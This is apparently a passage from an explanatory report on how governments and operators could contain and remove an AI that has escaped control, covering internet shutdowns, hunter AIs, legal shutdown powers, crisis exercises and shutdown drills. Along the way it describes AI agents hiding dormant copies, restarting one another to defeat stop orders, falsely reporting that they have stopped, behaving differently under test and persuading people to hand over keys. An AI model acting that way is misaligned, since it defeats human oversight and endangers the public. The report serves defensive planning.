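A pulse would do enormous harm to people. The Iberian blackout ended within a day, but a pulse could damage grid equipment across a whole continent. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. The pulse might also hurt people more than it hurt the AI, which could have shielded machines or backup copies, while the defenders would have lost their computers. Vermeer concludes that the conditions for success are extremely unlikely to all be met. If defenders know where the AI is running, they can cut the power there instead.

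### Shutting down the internet

A global internet shutdown would aim to stop the AI from copying itself to new computers and from coordinating its existing copies. The internet has no central switch, so Vermeer considers three partial methods.

| Method | Main obstacle | How the AI might continue |
|---|---|---|
| The largest carriers stop announcing routes to their networks | Most are probably outside the US, and nearly all would have to act together | Through smaller or private networks |
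| The root servers of the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses, stop answering | Twelve organisations run them, nine of them based in the US | By using numerical addresses directly |
| Staff disconnect exchange points, where networks meet, and undersea cables | Thousands of people would have to work at hundreds of sites | Through satellites, private cables and connections within countries |

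Vermeer considers the second method the easiest to carry out, but it would hinder people much more than the AI. He calls the domain name system "a solution to a human problem". A program can store numeric addresses and doesn't need the names people use to remember them. Most name lookups would fail after about a day, which would also affect the engineers trying to remove the AI.

Disconnecting cables is more promising as a way to slow the AI. There are more than 1,000 internet exchange points and 600 undersea cables, some still planned, but a few sites carry much of the traffic. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables could disrupt a significant majority of it.

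How much this would help depends on what the AI needs to send. Suppose the only remaining connection between two regions carries one megabit per second. A one-terabyte model would take about 93 days to cross it, but a 10-kilobyte message would take less than a tenth of a second. The shutdown would almost stop large models from spreading between the regions, but existing copies could still exchange short instructions.

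Shutting down the internet would severely harm people if nobody had prepared for it. Vermeer lists industrial control, finance, public safety and traffic control among the services that now depend on the internet. He concludes that interfering with routes or domain names might be feasible for a time, if a capable AI could not find a way around it, but that physically disconnecting the whole internet is not feasible. All three methods would at best contain the AI, and people would have to organise its removal without the internet. Gruetzemacher is somewhat more hopeful because a partial shutdown can still disrupt an AI, though he expects the AI to keep spreading.

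### AI tools sent against the AI

Vermeer's third option is to release two kinds of specialised AI tools. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves widely and use up computing power, which would hinder the rogue AI but not remove it. A "hunter/killer" AI is meant to remove it completely by finding and deleting its copies.

Both would have to break into the same computers as the rogue AI and adapt to its countermeasures. A hunter that needs a person's approval for every step may be too slow to do this, but one that acts freely may itself escape control. A built-in kill switch would help people stop the hunter afterwards, though the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first. The hunter would have one advantage, since its operators could give it whole data centres to run on while the rogue AI had to steal its computing power.

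These tools would do less damage than a nuclear pulse or an internet shutdown if they worked as intended. But digital vermin would also slow down computers the AI had not reached, including any in hospitals, and a hunter might delete the wrong program. Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but stresses that they are highly speculative. Gruetzemacher would use them to remove an AI that other measures had already contained, because they do not immediately cut off its power or connections.

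Vermeer suggests first sending AI tools to hunt the attacking AI, then restricting the internet, with an electromagnetic pulse as a last resort. The tools need a network to reach their targets, so shutting down the internet first might strand them.

His pessimism applies to options that the United States could use alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. He left out local measures, such as dividing networks or cutting power to data centres. He concludes that governments should agree on plans beforehand, so that many countries could take such local measures quickly and together. The worm simulations support this conclusion, because carriers in them could contain Code-Red only by cooperating. But even a well-coordinated response could leave many places without networks or electricity for days.

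### What a long shutdown does to food, water and medicine

Gruetzemacher argues that losing digital infrastructure for days could cause severe shortages, and that the most drastic shutdowns could disrupt supplies of food, water and medicine for billions of people. Water companies need electricity to pump and treat water, and shops, pharmacies and their suppliers use networks to order stock, send lorries and take payments. Cold countries could also lose their heating if gas deliveries failed in winter. Nobody has measured the effects of a shutdown on this scale, so these predictions are inferred from how supply chains work.

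The harm would build up unevenly, because a city can live on its reserves for a while and serious trouble begins when one of them runs out. All the reserves in the next table are invented.

| Supply | Reserve without preparation | Reserve with preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Drinking water | 1 day in tanks | 7 days, with generators for the pumps |
| Electricity for hospitals | 2 days of diesel | 7 days, with larger tanks |
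| Food in shops | 3 days | 14 days, with local stocks and orders on paper |
| Insulin in pharmacies | 10 days | 30 days, with larger stocks |

If defenders need five days to remove the AI, the unprepared city runs out of water, hospital electricity and food before they finish. Its leaders would be under great pressure to restore the power and networks early, while the prepared city's leaders could wait until the AI was removed.

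Gruetzemacher wants societies to prepare for the harm that containment would cause, partly because leaders are more likely to order a justified shutdown if they expect the population to come through it. Suppose a shutdown would prevent 10,000 deaths if the attack is real, but would itself cause 5,000 deaths whether or not it is. Ordering it saves lives on average only if the attack is more than 50% likely to be real. If preparation cuts the deaths from the shutdown to 500, the threshold falls to 5%. (These figures are invented too.)

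Gruetzemacher adds that an AI planning to take control might be deterred if it expected people to carry out such a shutdown. This part of his argument is weaker, because it applies only to a system that weighs the risk of failure, and there is no evidence that a future AI would be deterred. Preparing for a shutdown could also make leaders too ready to order one on a doubtful alarm. But food stocks and generators would also save lives in storms and ordinary blackouts, so they are worth having even if nobody ever orders a shutdown.

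### Why removal has to come before restoration

The AI may return once power and networks are restored. Any computer that still holds a copy can start running it again, and an AI that expected a shutdown might have hidden dormant copies on ordinary devices. Gruetzemacher describes a hypothetical program that detects signs that restrictions are easing and then restarts the AI. A second attack could be worse, since the AI might have learned from its failure.

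Deleting nearly all copies of the AI may gain defenders little time if the rest can keep multiplying. Suppose defenders delete 99% of 10,000 copies. The remaining 100 would be back to 10,000 in fewer than seven doublings, or about a week if they double daily. Deleting 99.99% would leave one copy, which would take about two weeks. Defenders also have to close the weaknesses that let the AI spread, so that any surviving copies multiply more slowly or not at all.

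Responders could restore services in stages. Gruetzemacher suggests that data centres restart in a "safe mode" in which staff can run checks before returning to normal work. A region might also get its electricity back while its networks stay disconnected. Water pumps and hospital equipment could then run under local control, and copies of the AI would have power but no way to reach other regions. Staff could then reconnect networks one district at a time, and disconnect a district again if new copies appeared there.

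The surest way to remove the AI is to replace the computers and network equipment. Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would do this unless the damage was already close to threatening humanity's survival. He accepts that recovery can begin while a contained AI still exists, although it will be harder. Recovery would probably have to begin that way after a worldwide attack, because nobody could prove that every phone and home computer was clean. As with computer worms, an outbreak shrinks as long as each copy makes, on average, fewer than one other before somebody removes it. This offers some reassurance, but less if a single surviving copy could do great harm, for instance inside the control system of a dam.

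### Is the scenario too remote, or the system too capable?

Some sceptics consider the scenario too unlikely to justify this kind of planning. Sienicki and Sienicki, who take the risk seriously, make the objection more precise by requiring separate evidence for each step. Breaking into a network does not prove that an AI can spread worldwide, and causing a global disaster does not prove that it can prevent people from recovering. If there were five such steps, each with a one in five chance, all five would happen once in 3,125 cases.

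Multiplying the probabilities in this way probably understates the risk, because the steps are not independent. A system capable of the first step would be more likely to manage the next. Still, the low odds are a good reason to give priority to measures that are useful even without such an attack, such as local reserves, manual controls and agreements between network operators, and to spend little on preparing electromagnetic pulses.

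Other sceptics believe that planning is pointless because people could never contain an AI far more intelligent than themselves. Gruetzemacher says this assumption is one reason so few researchers have studied the problem. He replies that defenders do not have to outsmart the AI if they rely on physical and mathematical limits that intelligence cannot change. A 128-bit encryption key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A computer that tried a trillion trillion of them every second would need about 11 million years to go through them all.

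Gruetzemacher would apply this to robots by requiring them to obtain regular encrypted authorisation from computers under human control. The robots' hardware would check for this authorisation, and no software could override the check. An AI could still try to steal the key or persuade somebody to hand it over. Requiring three people to approve the key's use would make persuasion harder. If the AI had a 10% chance of persuading each person independently, it would have a 0.1% chance of persuading all three, although an argument that convinces one might well convince the others.

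Few machines have such protections today, and Gruetzemacher accepts that regaining control could be impossible in some situations. For those, he recommends only changes made beforehand to prevent them, not a response plan. Vermeer likewise concludes that prevention matters most. The sceptics may therefore be right about an AI that has already spread everywhere and can maintain its own power stations and chips. Until then, the AI depends on equipment that people own and can switch off, though they have more of it to find each day the AI spreads.

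## Who may order a shutdown, and how is it rehearsed?

The owner of a piece of equipment may usually switch it off, but it is much less clear who else may. A chemical company can stop its own vessel, and a cloud company can usually suspend a customer who is attacking others, without asking the government. Rules on advanced AI in the EU, the US and China mostly require developers to prepare for emergencies and report them. In September 2026 the UK government rejected a proposed power to order shutdowns. Even a clear right to stop an AI system helps little if the people who hold that right have never practised a shutdown.

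### Who can act at each level

| Who | What they can stop | Why they may act | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant operator | Its own machines, logins and network links | It owns them | The AI can go on attacking others |
| AI developer | Models on its own computers, and customers' accounts | Ownership and contracts | Copies on other people's computers keep running |
| Cloud provider | The servers and connections it rents out | Its contract with the customer | It may not know what the servers are doing |
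| Regulator | Little directly, but it may be able to order a company to act | Legislation | Legal procedures take time |
| Government | Whatever emergency law allows | Legislation, sometimes with a court order | Its powers may be unclear or end at the border |

Plant operators, developers and cloud providers can act within minutes if they have decided beforehand who may give the order. Responding to a request from another organisation takes longer. If the chemical plant's crew asks a cloud provider to stop an agent running on the provider's servers, the provider has to verify the request, because an attacker could make the same request to take a hospital offline. A national cyber security agency that both companies know could vouch for the request, as long as it has staff on duty at night.

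### Reporting duties in the EU and the US

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares China's rules with those of the EU and two US states. The EU and state rules set deadlines for developers to report serious incidents.

| Rule | Incident | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, July 2025 | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
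| The same code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Safety incident | 72 hours |

These deadlines are too long to help contain an attack as fast as the one in Booz Allen's laboratory, though a developer may report sooner. A report can still serve as a warning to other organisations the same agent might attack next.

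The EU code is voluntary, but developers of the most powerful models who do not sign it must show in another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026, Article 93 of the Act has let the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. That could end sales of a dangerous model but would not stop a copy on a criminal's computer. For "high-risk" uses, such as safety components in water and electricity supply, Article 14 requires that a person be able to halt the system in a safe state. The EU has postponed that duty until December 2027 at the earliest.

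The US has no comprehensive federal law on AI. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act was still at a very early stage in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. Federal and state officials who wanted to stop an AI by cutting its electricity would also face the legal obstacles described in the Brown white paper.

### China's emergency plan

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as hazards that need "mass monitoring and prevention". Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophes caused by AI.

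China's Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into four phases: preparing, watching for early signs, responding, and rebuilding. In September 2025 a national standards committee, TC260, issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. Under separate rules from August 2023, developers must register models that could influence public opinion and pass a security assessment before release.

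Zhang and colleagues consider China's preparations underdeveloped because its rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. They want developers to commit in advance to specific safety measures for when a model becomes dangerously capable. They compare their proposal to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes, while containing an attack that has already begun is closer to a fire escape. Listing AI as a national hazard also doesn't establish whose shutdown orders a data centre's night staff should follow.

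### The UK's rejected kill switch

The House of Lords debated a kill switch on 1 September 2026, according to *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026). Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, had proposed adding one to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. He argued that ministers "currently lack clear statutory power to direct an emergency shutdown", as LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026) reports. He called the power a "vital safety net" for halting a runaway system before it can compromise critical infrastructure, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

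Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, had already proposed something similar in the House of Commons. ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment* contains the text, which would have allowed regulations to give a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems in them, during an AI emergency. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that the plan also covered shutdown equipment, regular emergency exercises, conditions for restarting and a right to challenge an order in the High Court.

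The Cabinet Office rejected the idea on 11 September. Its spokesperson said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking access to models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. They added that companies are responsible for making their products safe, and that the Bill would already improve the security of essential services and data centres. Officials were still considering narrower measures.

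The government is right that a British order could not stop a model running in Texas, but that is a weak reason to do without a power over data centres in Britain, where an attacking AI might also be running. A stronger objection is that ministers could misuse the power or act on a false alarm, which is why Sobel's provisions on court challenges and restarting mattered.

UK ministers have also sought amendments to the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) that would let them order providers of essential services to stop using, disable or remove a supplier's products if these could endanger national security. A minister could perhaps use this power to make a water company switch off an AI agent. The order would have to be necessary and proportionate, and allow a reasonable time to comply. The minister would have to consult the company and the supplier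 first, unless doing so would harm national security. This procedure is better suited to removing a distrusted product over months than to stopping an attack that lasts an hour.

On 19 October the government proposed a further amendment to help it investigate how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Smith writes that the new clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems (*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, 2026). The power to inspect could prevent some attacks, but it is different from the power to order a shutdown.

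It is also unsettled which regulator would be in charge. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* describes proposals to create a single cyber regulator and to give the AI Security Institute legal powers. The government has resisted creating a single regulator.

### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise

Leaders with enough legal power still have to decide how to use it. In the crisis exercise that Smith and colleagues describe, four groups totaling 50 people faced this problem over two months from spring 2025. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, seven of them at the most senior level, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In each two-hour session, they played members of a White House committee that advises the president on national security.

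In the first turn, a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, robots, drones, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks are under way around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. The participants must recommend a response and ways to prevent further attacks. In the second turn, a week later, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack, have spread worldwide and are taking over factories, for unknown reasons.

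The participants wanted very different responses in the first turn, depending on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Response that participants favoured | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired partner |
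| A rogue AI agent | Quickly lock down networks to stop it spreading | Necessary partner |

The US could hardly ask China to help it close networks while sending forces to the Taiwan Strait. If it wrongly blamed China, it might start a war and lose the partner it needed most, and if it wrongly blamed an AI, it might share its defensive plans with the attacker. But waiting for proof would give a real rogue AI another week to spread.

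The participants named several measures that made sense whoever was responsible: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. They called these "no-regret" responses. That term is a little optimistic, since isolating a data centre can cut off a hospital's records. But a government can begin containment without knowing who the attacker is, and wait for evidence before retaliating.

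All four groups doubted that the US could shut down machines on a large scale. They did not know which machines were most at risk or how to coordinate with all the companies that ran them. Some participants wanted physical shutdown switches built into the machines, because an attacker might have compromised the software. One group pointed out that the AI might also have compromised the telephone network needed to give orders.

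The participants believed the US had no detailed response plan, and they wanted one. Peter Huang, who took part in a different exercise, made the same complaint in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown*: "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual".

These exercises show what experienced people would want to know in a crisis, but not whether their choices would work. RAND's players also received a firm answer about the attacker after a week, which real investigators might not get.

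### The missing threshold for an emergency

RAND's 2025 study of preparedness for loss of control found no clear thresholds for triggering an emergency response to an incident. Developers' safety frameworks also differ on when to pass a problem to higher authorities. Governments and companies disagree on which abilities or warning signs matter. They rely heavily on developers' own tests and monitoring, with few independent checks. RAND warns that containment may fail if an AI gains control of enough resources before anybody detects it.

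Thresholds exist for other purposes. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a framework with "yellow lines" that call for more safeguards and "red lines" that can block a model's release. Both are based on what a model can do, usually before anyone has misused it. Zhang and colleagues define an AI catastrophe as an event likely to cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, but officials who waited for harm on that scale before ordering a shutdown would act far too late.

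An emergency threshold should instead depend on what an AI system is doing while the harm is still small. The next table is an invented example of how a country might set these thresholds.

| What somebody observes | Who acts | What they may do without further approval |
|---|---|---|
| An agent uses a login that nobody gave it | The company running the agent | Suspend all the agent's logins |
| An agent is still active five minutes after a stop order | The developer or cloud provider | Stop every related job and alert the national cyber agency |
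| The same agent is active in three organisations that did not install it | The national cyber agency | Ask providers to isolate the affected computers and warn others |
| The agent threatens lives, and an operator refuses to act | A minister | Order a shutdown, if the law allows it, with a court review soon afterwards |

Numbers like these are hard to justify. Three organisations, for example, may be too many if one of them runs a dam. But if everyone knows the threshold, even a poor one, officials can improve it after each exercise. Without one, they have to argue about when to begin while the attack is spreading. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is an existing threshold of this kind, although it covers only the company's own systems.

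### The stand-down drill

RAND recommends that developers regularly practise their escalation procedures. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a more specific rehearsal, the stand-down drill. Staff tell an agent to stop, then check that it has lost access to their systems and has stopped acting. The article argues that organisations should give agents no access until they are sure the agents will stop.

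Staff need both checks because an agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. The model might reply that it has stopped while the harness is still carrying out an earlier request. An inactive agent might also still have a working login. Staff should therefore judge whether the shutdown worked from the records of the machines the agent was using, and ignore the agent's own reports.

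Organisations also have to test agents working as a team. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to a METR investigation cited by Homeland Security News Wire. Testing the agents one at a time could not have revealed this coordination.

Suppose three agents can restart one another, and a running agent takes 20 seconds to restart one that has stopped. Each agent passes the shutdown drill when tested alone. But if staff stop one of the three every 30 seconds, the others restart it before staff reach the next, so at least two agents are always running. Staff have to stop all three at the same time and close the channel the agents use to communicate.

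### A drill with pass criteria

The chemical plant could run the following drill, first on a copy of its control system so that a mistake cannot damage the real vessel.

1. Staff start three harmless agents that record temperatures, suggest set points and order supplies. Each has two logins, a way to message the others and a background program that writes one line to a file every minute.
2. At a time the shift does not know in advance, an organiser sends an alarm. The shift has to decide what to do, give the stop order and run the simulated vessel by hand.
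3. Other staff try every login from a different computer and watch for any activity over the next hour.
4. The shift restores the agents one at a time.

| What staff measure | Standard for a pass (limits invented) | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Time to halt | The shift decides within 4 minutes of the alarm, and all activity ends within 60 seconds of the order | A background program writes another line ten minutes later |
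| Remaining access | Every login fails, both immediately and an hour later | A login that one agent shared with another still opens a controller |
| Services kept alive | The vessel stays within safe limits, and its alarms and cooling keep working | The crew cannot read the temperature without the network they have cut |
| Safe restart | Nothing restarts by itself, the set points match an approved copy, and a person approves each agent's return | An old command runs as soon as staff restore a login |

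The plant has to pass all four tests. Stopping the agents in ten seconds is no success if the cooling stops with them.

The time allowed for the decision depends on how soon the vessel could burst. In the earlier example, it might burst after 20 minutes of overheating, and the crew needed 12 minutes to notice the attack and 3 to shut off the heating. That leaves 5 minutes to decide, so a 4-minute limit gives a one-minute margin. At the average rate of the Hugging Face intrusion, an agent could take two or three more actions within the 60-second limit. A plant whose equipment could fail sooner needs shorter limits.

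The SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, suggests questions that could extend the drill: whether anyone would be paged within an hour on a Saturday, how long it would take to replace every login and key, and when staff last did this in practice. Staff can also pick one account at random and time how long they need to find out what it can reach. If this takes two days, they will not be able to cancel the right logins within a minute.

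Organisations outside the plant can rehearse their part by telephone. The plant calls the cloud provider's emergency number, the provider checks who is calling, and both record how long it takes to reach somebody authorised to suspend the servers. They can do this without interrupting any customer's service.

### How much a pass is worth

A single pass is weak evidence. If an organisation has run *n* similar, independent drills without a failure, the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is:

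**highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

| Drills passed in a row | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |

Software could run 300 drills on research agents in a few days, but a plant that holds one drill a month with its night shift would need 25 years to run as many. The plant should therefore automate the technical checks and save the staff's time for rehearsing decisions and manual control.

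The formula also holds only if a real attack resembles the drills, which it may not. RAND warns that models may behave differently in tests, and a hijacked agent may ignore an order that a harmless one obeys. A drill in which the agent obeys the stop order doesn't test the plant's kill switch, so some drills should include a program written to ignore the order, which staff then have to block from outside.

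If an attacker's agent were running on somebody else's computer, the time to halt would not apply, but the practice in cancelling logins, closing the network and running the vessel by hand would still help. Staff can check only the logins and programs they know about. They should repeat the drill whenever the model, the harness or the agent's access changes. If the plant gives its agent a new tool in March, a drill passed in February no longer covers everything the agent can do.
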